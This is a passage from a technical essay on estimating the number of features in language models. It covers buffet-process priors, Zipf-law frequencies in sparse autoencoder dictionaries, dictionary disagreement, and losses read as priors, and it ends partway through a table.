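The number of distinct features is hard to check because nobody has a complete list. The priors also make predictions about how often each feature occurs, which is easier to measure, at least for common features.

With α alone, the probabilities fall geometrically with rank, as the stick-breaking construction showed. For large α, the feature of rank r has a probability of about

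x = e^(−r/α)

With α = 50, the probability halves every 35 ranks and reaches one in a billion at rank 1,036, so a billion tokens reveal only about a thousand features.

A larger c makes the probabilities fall more slowly with rank. With c = 100,000, the probability of the rare features halves only every 3.5 million ranks. However, the common features also become much rarer, because α still fixes the sum of all the probabilities at about 50. Even the most common feature has a probability of only about one in 8,000. The prior then predicts 46 million features, but all of them are too rare to represent a property as common as being a noun.

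A discount makes room for both common and very rare features. For small x, Broderick and colleagues show that the number of features with a probability of at least x approaches Cx^(−σ), where

C = (α/σ) · Γ(1 + c) / (Γ(1 − σ)Γ(c + σ))

The feature of rank r has roughly the probability at which this count reaches r, so

x = (C/r)^(1/σ)

So frequency falls as rank to the power −s, where s = 1/σ is the Zipf exponent. It is named after Zipf's law for words, in which s is about 1, so the tenth most common word is roughly a tenth as frequent as the most common. For α = 50, c = 1 and σ = 0.5, C is 63.7 and s is 2. The feature of rank 10,000 then occurs on about 4 in 100,000 tokens, and that of rank 100,000 on about 4 in 10 million. In simulations by Broderick and colleagues, the ranked probabilities followed such a curve with little noise beyond the hundredth rank.

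The discount also determines how many features are very rare. As the sample grows, the share of distinct features that occur on exactly one item approaches σ, and the share on exactly two approaches σ(1 − σ)/2. With σ = 0.5, these shares are a half and an eighth. Without a discount, the number of features seen only once stays near αc even as more data is added.

Since σ is below 1, s must be above 1, which rules out the exact form of Zipf's law, s = 1. The same restriction applies to any infinite list of features, not only to the buffet process, if the average L0 is to be finite. The average L0 is the sum of the frequencies of all the features, because a feature that is active on 1% of tokens adds 0.01 to the average. If the feature of rank r is active on a fraction 1/r of tokens, the average L0 is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which comes to 10.7 for 25,000 features and 17.6 for 25 million. Each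 tenfold increase in the number of features adds another 2.3, so an infinite list would have an infinite average L0. The sum is finite if s is even slightly above 1, and Broderick and colleagues regard a finite sum as necessary for any physically realistic model.

A trained dictionary has a finite number of latents, so it can follow Zipf's law exactly without contradiction. The difficulty arises only when someone extends the measured curve to features the dictionary does not contain.

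### Frequencies measured in trained dictionaries

To measure s, one runs a dictionary over text, counts how often each latent is active, ranks the latents by count and plots frequency against rank on logarithmic axes. A power law appears as a straight line with slope −s.

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for dictionaries that Gao and colleagues had released. The fitted curve has R² = 0.982, meaning that it accounts for 98.2% of the variation, and between ranks 100 and 20,000 the figure is 99.6%. For activations of the size found in GPT-2 small, the fit makes frequency proportional to

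1/(r + 6.8)^s, with s about 1.0

The offset of 6.8 flattens the curve for the most common latents. In a dictionary of 25,000 latents with an average L0 of 50, a pure 1/r law implies that the most common latent would be active on more than 400% of tokens, which is impossible. With the offset, the figure is 79%.

Beyond rank 20,000, latents are active less often than the curve predicts. Ayonrinde attributes the shortfall to training. A latent that is rarely active receives few updates, so it improves slowly, becomes less useful for reconstruction and is active even less often, until it dies. Ayonrinde calls a latent "dying" if it is among the least active quarter and is active at less than 60% of the frequency the fitted curve predicts. An extra loss term trains these latents on the remaining reconstruction error. One of the designs in the same paper assigns each latent a quota of tokens from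 a Zipf curve. Dictionaries trained that way follow the curve by construction, so they can't be used as evidence for it.

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar pattern in three TopK dictionaries for Gemma-2-2b. The dictionaries have about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents, with k set to 64, 128 and 256, so the average latent in each is active on one token in 256. The exponents range from 1.00 to 1.20 and R² from 0.868 to 0.887, a clearly worse fit than Ayonrinde's. In the tail, the frequencies drop sharply below the fitted line. The plots make this drop look smaller than it is, because the rarer half of a dictionary of 65,000 latents takes up only about 6% of the width of a logarithmic axis.

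An exponent of 1.20 corresponds to σ = 0.83. If that exponent held for an endless list of features, the growth formula with α = 50 and c = 1 would predict about two billion distinct features in one billion tokens. Even the billionth token would have, on average, between one and two features that had never occurred before. An exponent of 1.00 corresponds to σ = 1, which the model excludes.

Such a forecast holds if the straight line continues through the tail, because the number of features then grows as a power of the amount of data. If the true frequencies bend downward, a prior without a discount, or one with a finite number of features, could describe them better, and the forecast would be far lower. So it matters whether the drop comes from the language model or from the way the dictionary was trained.

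The sharp drop is probably not due to too small a test sample. Peter and Søgaard counted activations on 100,000 tokens, with 256 active latents per token, which gives 25.6 million activations. If these followed a curve with s = 1.2, the rarest of the 65,000 latents would still have about eight, and with s = 1 it would have more than thirty. Such counts are noisy, especially if a latent's activations come in clumps, but they are large enough that chance alone would not produce a sharp drop across many latents.

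Undertraining is a more likely cause. Peter and Søgaard trained on 50 million tokens, at most a tenth as many as Google used for its public Gemma dictionaries. The average latent was active on about 200,000 of those tokens, but the rarest latent on a curve with s = 1.2 would have been active on only about 4,000. Ayonrinde's account of dying latents predicts a drop at the rare end. Training the same dictionary on much more text could test this explanation. If the drop moved toward rarer latents, undertraining would be the cause. If it stayed where it was, that would suggest the language model has fewer rare features than the power law implies.

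More recently, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents, with 16 active per token, on a different kind of model, which turns texts into vectors for search. They treated the latents as words in an ordinary keyword search engine and compared their frequencies with those of real words across a large collection of web passages. The latent frequencies are roughly Zipfian. The most frequent latents occur nearly everywhere, and below them the curve falls less steeply than the curve for words. The paper gives no exponent, but a slope flatter than that of words would be even harder to extend to an endless list than s = 1.

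### What the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries contain

The frequency curves describe only the latents a dictionary already has. To find what it lacks, one can list known concepts and look for a latent for each. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* with three dictionaries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model from Anthropic. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

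| Latents | Dead, over 10 million tokens | Alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

*Scaling Monosemanticity* looked for a concept by giving Claude 3 Sonnet a short text, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and taking the five latents that activated most strongly on the last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether the explanation singled out the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs when asked and can name individual streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

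Frequency largely determines which concepts are missing. Templeton and colleagues took between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each concept's name occurs in text similar to the training data. Chemical elements that are mentioned often almost always have a latent, and rarely mentioned ones do not. In each of the three dictionaries, a concept has an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency is slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. When they rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a latent roughly coincided for the three dictionaries.

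*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) gives a simple model of why frequency should matter so much. In the model, each feature is either present or absent, and one latent is enough to represent it. Each occurrence of a feature adds 1 to the loss if the feature has no latent, but only the sparsity penalty λ if it has one. Giving a latent to a feature with frequency p therefore lowers the expected loss by p(1 − λ), so the loss is lowest when a dictionary with m latents covers the m most frequent features. The argument can fail if some features vary continuously. In one of the paper's simulations, a single such feature took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

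If dictionaries learn concepts in order of frequency, starting with the most common, the Claude results give a second estimate of the Zipf exponent s, independent of the plots of latent frequencies. The rarest concept that a dictionary with m alive latents learns should have a frequency proportional to m^(−s). The number of alive latents grows by a factor of about 11 from the smallest dictionary to the largest, so this threshold frequency should fall by a factor of about 11 if s = 1 and about 130 if s = 2. Templeton and colleagues report thresholds that fit s = 1, and they suggest in a footnote that Zipf's law may explain the pattern.

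This estimate has a weakness because it relies on how often people write the names of things. Words follow Zipf's law with s near 1 anyway, and Templeton and colleagues chose concepts that a single unambiguous word can express. Word counts can't measure how often features for sarcasm or errors in code occur, and those frequencies could follow another curve. Michaud and colleagues say that the distribution of true feature frequencies is unknown.

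Based on this rule, Templeton and colleagues expect to need a dictionary with about a billion alive latents to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. If learning each feature takes a fixed number of examples, the training data must grow in the same proportion. They do not estimate the total number of features, but they think it quite likely that their dictionaries are orders of magnitude too small. They also think that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computation than training Claude 3 Sonnet.

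A dictionary can represent a concept without having a dedicated latent for it. Latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", for example, would together identify New York City. Some of the additional latents in a larger dictionary also divide a concept that a smaller one already represents. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponds to eleven more specific ones in the largest.

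A latent that appears dead may also represent a rare feature. In the worked example with σ = 0.5, a billion tokens contain about 3.6 million distinct features, but any 10 million of those tokens contain only about 360,000. In a test on 10 million tokens, the length Templeton and colleagues used, about nine in ten features would therefore count as dead. Some of the 22 million dead latents in the largest dictionary could in principle be such rare features. Most probably are not, since Gao and colleagues prevented most dead latents by changing the training, and Templeton and colleagues expect better training to reduce their number.

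To fit the buffet process to these counts, suppose that the alive latents are the distinct features in 10 million tokens and that α is 300, the upper limit on the average L0. With α alone, the expected number of features is about 5,000, which is too low by a factor of at least 200. Adding c can reproduce each count, but c must be about 330 for the smallest dictionary, 980 for the middle one and 5,200 for the largest. The language model, the layer and the amount of text are the same in all three cases, so the fitted c describes the dictionary, and its value for the language model remains unknown.

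Dictionaries have not grown steadily since 2024. The suite that He and colleagues published in 2026 has at most about 65,000 latents per dictionary. The "millions" of features in the paper's title is the total across dictionaries for different layers and for three places within each layer. That total is a poor estimate of the number of distinct features, because dictionaries for neighboring layers may well contain latents for the same features.

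### Forecasting features that nobody has seen yet

In genetics, the same priors give useful forecasts of how many variants, or differences from a reference genome, remain to be found. Sequencing costs money, so geneticists who have sequenced a first group of people want to know how many new variants a larger study would reveal. If people are the rows of a table and variants are its columns, new variants correspond to new dishes in the buffet process.

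Masoero and colleagues use the three-parameter version and estimate its parameters from the first group. If that group has N people and the follow-up study has M, the number of new variants has a Poisson distribution whose mean is the sum of the rates for customers N + 1 to N + M. For large M, this mean grows as M^σ. With σ = 0.5, for example, a follow-up study must be four times as large to find twice as many new variants. Their method also forecasts how many of the new variants will be rare, which matters because rare variants can contribute to disease.

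They tested the method on two cancer datasets, TCGA and MSK-IMPACT, and on gnomAD, a large database of human genomes. When the first study and the follow-up used the same sequencing conditions, the forecasts were competitive with the best existing methods and better than several recent ones. Unlike those methods, theirs can also make forecasts when the conditions change. A sequencing machine reads each position of the genome a random number of times and makes mistakes, so a study with fewer readings per position misses more variants. The model accounts for this error, so researchers can use it to choose between sequencing more people and sequencing each person more accurately.

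The forecasts are good even though the model wrongly treats variants as independent of one another, when people often inherit neighboring variants together. Masoero and colleagues keep the assumption because it makes the calculations much easier and the results hold up. So a violation of independence does not by itself rule out useful forecasts. The researchers are more careful about exchangeability and note that if later samples differed systematically from earlier ones, it would be hard to predict one from the other without knowing how they differ.

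A model that fits existing data well can still forecast poorly. Teh and Görür fitted two models to newsgroup posts, one with a discount and one with a higher c instead. For 500 posts, the growth formulas with their fitted parameters give about 11,100 distinct words with the discount and 11,600 without it. For a million posts, they give about 435,000 and 40,000. The totals at 500 posts are too close to show which model is better, but in this case the number of rare words favors the discount.

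Broderick and colleagues observed the same kind of compensation with images. They fitted models with and without a discount to 3,000 handwritten digits, and both used about the same number of features. In the model without a discount, a much higher c compensated for the difference, reaching the limit of about 100 that they had set.

For dictionaries, researchers would likewise have to settle the question using the rare latents, whose frequencies are the least reliable part of the measurements. Geneticists also have the advantage that a variant is in the genome whether or not anyone has sequenced it, so another laboratory can check for it. A latent exists only after someone has trained a dictionary of a chosen size, and running that dictionary on more text cannot reveal more latents than it has. To test a forecast of new features, researchers would have to train a larger dictionary, and the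 number of latents that survive would again depend on how the training went.

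## Whether there is a definite number of features to infer

Nobody knows whether a language model has a definite set of features the way human genomes have a definite set of variants. A Bayesian model can miscount the features even if the set is definite, and if it isn't, the inferred number describes only the particular dictionary that was trained.

### Features present, features seen and latents used

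Suppose that a language model has a definite set of M features, and that a sample of N tokens contains only K of them. The number of active latents in an autoencoder trained on the sample need not equal M or K. Leask and colleagues use an example with three colors and three shapes, so M is six. If one of the shapes never occurs in the sample, K is five. A dictionary with one latent for each combination of a color and a remaining shape has six latents, which equals M, but none of them matches a feature.

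The buffet process is a model of K. It assumes that M is infinite, so no data could lead to a finite estimate of M. Other priors make M finite. *The convergent Indian buffet process* (Ohn, 2022) draws M from a Poisson distribution and then uses a beta-Bernoulli model with M features. This is the process with a negative discount from the previous section, written with different parameters.

*Bayesian analysis of product feature allocation models* (2024) also considers a negative binomial distribution for M, which can be much more spread out than a Poisson distribution. The expected number of unseen features is then proportional to K plus a constant, according to a formula in *Bayesian nonparametric inference for modal missing species and features* (2026), so finding more features than expected raises the forecast of how many remain. With a Poisson distribution for M and fixed parameters, the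 forecast does not depend on K.

These two families of priors have few alternatives. *A characterization of product-form exchangeable feature probability functions* (Battiston, Favaro and colleagues, 2016) studies exchangeable priors whose formula has one factor for each feature, and each factor depends only on how many items have that feature. It proves that every such prior is either a buffet process with a possibly random α or a beta-Bernoulli model with a possibly random number of features. An analyst who chooses a prior from this class has to decide whether M is finite before seeing any data.

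### How a Bayesian count can go wrong

If the true number of features is finite, its posterior probability should ideally approach 1 as the data grow, a property statisticians call consistency. Good predictions do not guarantee consistency, because a model can describe the data well and still contain a few superfluous parts.

The best-known failure concerns Dirichlet process mixtures, which are related to the buffet process but assign each item to exactly one cluster, and the number of clusters can grow without limit. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, apply such a model to data from a single normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The model's clusters are normal distributions with variance 1 and unknown means, so a single cluster can match the data's distribution exactly. But the posterior probability that there is only one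 cluster goes to 0 as the amount of data grows.

The proof compares a single cluster with all the ways of moving k of the n items into a second one. With the concentration parameter at 1, these splits together have n/(k(n − k)) times the prior probability of a single cluster, or about 1/k when n is large. The data leave these odds about the same, because most splits fit worse than a single cluster but a few fit much better, and the average ratio of the two fits approaches 1. The posterior odds for moving one, two or three items are therefore about 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit.

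In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), Miller and Harrison show that the posterior also fails to concentrate on the true number of clusters for many other kinds of clusters, and for mixtures with a discount parameter. Their proof assumes a fixed concentration parameter, so it does not cover the many analyses that infer that parameter along with the clusters, as *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) points out. Miller and Harrison recommend putting a prior directly on the number of clusters, which is consistent under general conditions if the data come from a finite mixture of the assumed kind.

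There seems to be no published counterpart of this theorem for the buffet process, but the argument carries over in a simple case. Suppose that the activations are pure noise, so the true number of features is zero, and that someone fits the linear-Gaussian model to them with α, the noise level and the spread of the directions fixed. By the formula for P([Z]), the tables whose only column has m ones together have α/m times the prior probability of the empty table. The average ratio of their fit to that of the empty table again approaches 1. The odds in favor of one spurious feature therefore eventually exceed α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M) for any M. Since this sum grows without bound as M increases, the posterior probability of zero features goes to 0.

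For activations with hundreds of entries, this limit is too far off to matter. In 768 dimensions, with ρ = 1, giving a typical noise token its own feature worsens the fit by a factor of about 10³². The ratio averages 1 only because of tokens with extreme noise, which occur about once in 10⁵¹ tokens. With realistic amounts of text, wrong assumptions about the data are a bigger problem.

### What statisticians have proved about features and factors

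The closest positive result for the buffet process concerns the number of features that each pair of items shares. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Posterior Contraction Rate of Sparse Latent Feature Models with Application to Proteomics*, prove that the posterior for these shared counts converges to the truth if each feature belongs to only a small fraction of the items and there are far more measurements per item than items. Language model data instead has far more items than measurements per item, with perhaps a billion tokens and 768 measurements for each.

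Knowing exactly how many features each pair of tokens shares may not determine the total number of features. Suppose that each of three tokens has two features and that each pair of tokens shares exactly one. Three features can produce this pattern if each pair shares a different one. Four features can also produce it if all three tokens share one feature and each token has another of its own.

| | Three features | | | Four features | | | |
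|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the linear-Gaussian model, the probability of the data depends on the table only through the shared counts, so both tables fit any activations of these three tokens equally well, however many dimensions there are. Only the prior distinguishes them. By the formula for P([Z]), the table with four features is 8α/3 times as probable as the one with three, so the prior favors four features if α is above 0.375 and three if it is below. A fourth token could make the fits differ, for example if its only feature was one that only one earlier token had.

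Proofs about the number itself come from sparse factor models, which explain many measured variables by a few hidden factors. Here the rows of the buffet table are the variables, and a 1 means that a factor influences a variable. Ohn and Kim (2022), in *Posterior Consistency of Factor Dimensionality in High-Dimensional Sparse Factor Models*, prove that a buffet prior with two parameters finds the true number of factors if their influence is strong enough and the prior becomes stricter as the number of variables grows. They set the parameter that plays the role of α to

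p^(−Ar²)

where p is the number of variables, r is the largest number of variables that one factor influences, and A is a sufficiently large constant. Even with A = 1, p = 768 and r = 10, this is about 10⁻²⁸⁹. The proof also assumes fewer than half as many factors as variables, which excludes superposition.

Simulations suggest that a strict prior is needed. *A Bayesian sparse factor model with adaptive posterior concentration* (2023) reports that the same prior overestimates the number of factors unless α is small enough. In Ohn's simulations, with four true factors and 50 to 300 variables, the ordinary buffet process also found too many factors, and the excess grew with the number of variables. The version with a finite total did not have this problem.

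Overcounting is also hard to rule out with other priors. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering*, Bhattacharya and Bhattacharya (2026) use a Dirichlet process to merge redundant factors. They prove that their model does not settle on too few factors when the noise variances are known, but only conjecture that it does not settle on too many. In two simulations with 5 and 10 true factors, their model estimated the number correctly both times, while an established method estimated 13 and 22.

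### Dictionaries that disagree

All these theorems assume that the data come from a fixed set of features. There is reason to doubt this, because the latents in trained dictionaries change with dictionary size and even with the random seed.

When a dictionary grows, one latent often splits into several, as the base64 and San Francisco latents did. A general latent may also stop activating on cases that a more specific latent covers, which researchers call feature absorption. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give an example in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, using dictionaries for a Google embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. They looked for latents that respond to the initial letter "a" and to two-letter beginnings such as "ab". The table shows what share of the inputs with each beginning activates a given latent.

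| Dictionary size | Latent | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | Closest to "a" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | Closest to "a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | Closest to "ab" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 131,072 | Closest to "a" | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 131,072 | Closest to "ab" | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

Someone with only the dictionary of 2,048 latents would conclude that the model has no feature for the letter "a". Peng and colleagues explain the gap with an example about pets. Suppose that every text about a dog contains the directions for "pet" and "dog", and every text about a cat contains those for "pet" and "cat". If only two latents are available for these texts, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", which reconstruct each text with one active latent. With a third latent, the dictionary can represent "pet" separately from the two animals,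 but then each text needs two active latents. So a general latent can disappear because the dictionary is too small or because L0 is too low.

Leask and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that cannot be broken down further. Dictionaries can also reach nearly zero error without recovering any of the true features, as Tang, Saini and colleagues show on artificial data with known features in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They also describe a case with two features and two latents in which one latent responds to both features and the other is dead. The error is far from minimal, but small changes to only the encoder or only the decoder do not reduce it, so training can stall there. Counting live latents would then give one feature instead of two.

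Two training runs on the same activations can produce different latents even when every setting is the same. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite earlier work in which the overlap between runs was as low as 30% for standard autoencoders. They trained their own autoencoders on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using 16,384 latents and 500 million tokens. To compare two runs, they paired the latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. With the training settings that gave the best agreement, the average was about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders.

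Common latents agree much better than rare ones:

| Activations per million tokens | Number of latents | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Latents with similar directions usually have similar meanings. About five in six pairs had a similarity above 0.58. A language model compared written explanations of the two latents in a sample of these pairs and rated their similarity of meaning 8.3 out of 10 on average. Pairs with a similarity between 0.11 and 0.19 averaged 2.2.

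Runs can disagree even when there is a definite number of features, because the dictionary is too large or too small. Song and colleagues also trained dictionaries on artificial data with a known set of features. With 160 latents for 80 true features, the average similarity to the true directions was 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77, because several latents could represent the same feature, in ways that differed between runs. With 80 latents for 800 features, the similarity to the true directions was 0.75 and the similarity between runs was 0.60.

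A mathematical guarantee that real dictionaries will agree is not practical. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem under which two dictionaries with m latents, k of them active, must agree if both exactly reproduce a suitable set of activations. For m = 16,384 and k = 32, this set has about 10²⁰⁰ activations. The requirement is probably far stricter than necessary. In a toy test with m = 16 and k = 3, the theorem's set has 940,800 activations, but TopK recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97 from 50,000.

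### When one feature uses many latents

Splitting has another possible cause, which is a bigger problem for counting features. Some features may vary continuously in several dimensions, so their contributions to the activation trace a curve or a surface, called a feature manifold. The simplest example is a circle. When Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points from a circle, each latent covered an arc. Further latents covered shorter arcs and kept reducing the loss slightly, until there were dozens of latents for one feature.

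Their model of training divides m latents among features. Feature frequencies follow a power law with Zipf exponent s. A feature with n latents adds a loss proportional to n^(−t) each time it occurs, so a small t means that additional latents keep helping for a long time. (The paper writes 1 + α for s and β for t.)

In the best allocation, no transfer of a latent from one feature to another reduces the total loss. The number of latents for the feature of rank r is then proportional to r^(−s/(1 + t)). If t is greater than s − 1, this number falls slowly with rank, and the number of features that the dictionary covers grows in proportion to m. If t is less than s − 1, the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary becomes, and the number of features covered grows only as

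m^((1 + t)/s)

With s = 1.5 and t = 0.05, for example, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large covers only five times as many features.

A single continuous feature can be enough to cause this. In the simulation where 100 million latents cover only 3 million features, the most common feature is continuous, all the others are either present or absent, and s is 1.5. Each latent goes to the feature where it reduces the loss most. Each additional latent for the continuous feature reduces the loss by less than the one before, but the uncovered features are so rare that covering one would reduce it even less. If t is 0.1, the two reductions become equal when about 3.3 million features are covered, which is close to the simulated result. About 97% of the latents then describe the continuous feature.

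Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries are in this situation, since nobody knows s or t for the features of a real model. They tried to estimate s from two public dictionaries for Gemma, where latent frequencies fall with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. They treat these as values of s − 1, but by their own definition they are values of s, and with s below 1 the number of features covered always grows in proportion to m. The exponents of 1.0 to 1.2 that Peter and Søgaard measured would put the critical value of t between 0 and 0.2. Neither estimate is reliable here, because covering one feature with many latents changes the latent frequencies.

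The value of t depends on the shape of the manifold. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a t of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. When the points also varied in their distance from the center, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. They consider the second case more realistic because features in real models vary in strength. They think it is probably the best argument that the problem does not arise in practice.

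Real dictionaries give some support to this view. If thousands of latents covered one manifold, many would have nearly identical directions. In some of the Gemma dictionaries, only 10 to 100 latents had a neighbor with a cosine similarity above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues examined these latents in one dictionary and found that all the neighbors were dead. In an image recognition network, many more latents had such close neighbors, though these could be duplicates.

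The buffet process handles continuous features poorly, even when they use few latents. At two latents per dimension, an eight-dimensional feature takes up 16 columns of the table. An analyst could count those columns as one, eight or 16 features, and the prior doesn't help to choose between these counts because it treats every column as a separate feature.

### The case for a definite set

Peng and colleagues argue that the disagreements between dictionaries are compatible with a definite set of features, which they call atomic. They postulate that every vector the model produces is a sum of at most L out of M fixed directions, each with a strength of zero or more. They also postulate that the directions are different enough that no two such sums coincide.

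The postulate and one further assumption imply that no other exact description is as economical. A different dictionary cannot reduce the maximum L0 below L, and it can have fewer than M latents only if some inputs need at least 2L active latents.

The uniqueness theorem does not cover the example of colors and shapes, where a dictionary of nine latents lowers L0 from two to one. The theorem assumes that every combination of L features occurs, with varying strengths, but nothing in the example is both red and blue. Language has many such exclusions (no word starts with both C and D, for instance), so the theorem may not apply to real models either.

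A theorem with a weaker assumption about combinations applies to dictionaries that are too small, as real ones probably are. If L0 is set to L and training gets close to the lowest possible error, a dictionary of m latents recovers every atomic feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond rank m. Peng and colleagues call this the recovery principle. It implies that larger dictionaries keep the common features and add rarer ones, instead of dividing everything more and more finely. They extend it to hierarchies such as pets, dogs and cats, where the general feature is present whenever a specific one is.

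The guarantee is weak for realistic frequencies. If the Zipf exponent s is above 1, the number of features that a dictionary of size m is guaranteed to recover grows as m^(1 − 1/s). With s = 1.2, doubling that number takes a dictionary 64 times as large. In simulations, however, Peng and colleagues found that dictionaries recover a much larger share of features than the theorem guarantees.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, one from Google and one based on Llama, with TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents trained on 90 million texts. If the recovery principle holds, many latents of a small dictionary should reappear in all larger ones. In the dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions for the Google model and 69% for the Llama-based one had a match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in each of the five larger sizes. Chance can't explain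 this, because two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When they matched latents by the texts that activate them instead of by direction, the shares were 60% and 66%.

Dictionaries trained on different texts should also share the features that occur often. Across pairs of dictionaries trained on five different sets of text, 26% to 59% of the latents matched. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, at most 15% matched, and usually almost none did. The dictionaries' matches are therefore less likely to merely reflect similarities between the texts.

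The theory also predicts that general features lost to splitting return in large enough dictionaries. The latent for the letter "a" did return, and general and specific features in three hierarchies were on average easiest to find in the two largest dictionaries. When the smaller dictionaries had the same L0 as the largest, the latent for "a" was not lost, which suggests that a low L0 had caused the loss.

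These results are evidence against the view that all latents are arbitrary products of dictionary size, but they mostly concern common features. About 2,900 latents in the dictionary of 4,096 persisted, equal to 2% of the size of the largest dictionary, and no larger dictionary was available to test the largest one's other latents in the same way. When Peng and colleagues compared the largest dictionaries for the two models, about 11,000 of 131,072 latents had closely matching activations, or 27,000 under a looser criterion.

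The theory also depends on a well-chosen L0. Nobody knows L for a real model, and setting L0 too low blends features, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in artificial data. It is also uncertain whether the findings apply to the activations of ordinary language models, which belong to single tokens rather than whole texts. Peng and colleagues call tests on such activations a natural next step.

Even if those tests succeed, they will not determine M. Under the recovery principle, larger dictionaries recover more features, starting with the most common, but the principle does not specify how many features there are in total. Estimating M would still require extrapolating from the frequencies of the features already found.

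## What sparse autoencoder losses assume about features

How often a latent is active depends partly on the loss used to train the dictionary, because the loss determines how much a latent must improve the reconstruction to justify activating it. Each of the common losses corresponds to a prior over latents. The beta-Bernoulli model penalizes activating a rare latent more than activating a common one, by an amount that can be calculated exactly, whereas the usual priors do not.

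### A loss as a search for the most probable code

Call the list of strengths z for one token its code. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given the activation x is proportional to P(x | z) × P(z). Suppose that the activation equals the reconstruction x̂ plus normally distributed noise, independent in each entry and with variance τ². Then P(x | z) is proportional to exp(−‖x − x̂‖²/2τ²). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2τ² gives, up to a constant,

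loss = ‖x − x̂‖² − 2τ² ln P(z)

The code with the lowest loss is therefore the most probable one, and any penalty added to the squared error implies a prior P(z). This interpretation comes from older work on sparse coding, and *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the main types of sparse autoencoder.

The L1 penalty λ(z₁ + … + zₘ) corresponds to a Laplace prior on each strength, restricted to positive values because strengths can't be negative. Its density is proportional to exp(−λzᵢ/2τ²). A strength drawn from this prior is never exactly zero, so the prior unrealistically implies that all m latents are active in a typical code. Zeros appear in training only because the single most probable code often contains them.

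An L0 penalty adds λ for each active latent, whatever its strength. JumpReLU autoencoders, in which a latent activates only above a learned threshold, use this penalty. To find the matching prior, suppose that each of the m latents switches on independently with the same probability π. A token's row in the table of zeros and ones then has probability

π^L0 · (1 − π)^(m − L0) = (1 − π)^m · (π/(1 − π))^L0

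Each additional active latent multiplies this by π/(1 − π). Its cost, meaning the increase in −ln P, is

ln((1 − π)/π)

so λ = 2τ² ln((1 − π)/π). For the GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, π is 0.0026 and the cost is 5.95. With logarithms to base 2 the same cost is 8.6 bits, where one bit corresponds to halving the probability. Activating a latent pays off only if it lowers the squared error by at least 11.9τ².

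An active latent also needs a strength. Lubana and colleagues treat all strengths up to some maximum as equally likely, so specifying one of 128 rounded levels adds 7 bits per active latent. Without a fixed precision, the comparison between a latent being on and being off would depend on the units used to measure strength.

TopK assigns equal probability to every set of k latents and zero probability to sets of any other size. The table compares these priors with the beta-Bernoulli model, leaving out the bits needed to encode activation strengths.

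| Training rule or model | What it assumes about one token | Cost of activating a latent |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | All strengths follow the same exponential distribution | Proportional to its strength |
| L0 penalty | All latents switch on with the same probability π | ln((1 − π)/π) |
| TopK | Exactly k latents are active | Zero up to k, infinite beyond |
| Beta-Bernoulli | Latent i switches on with its own probability πᵢ | ln((1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ) |

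All four also treat tokens as independent once the probabilities are known, which is a doubtful assumption for running text.

### When rare latents cost more

In the beta-Bernoulli model, the penalty for activating a latent depends on how often the latent is active. The last column below gives the reduction in squared error needed to offset this penalty.

| Latent is active on | Cost in bits | Required reduction in squared error |
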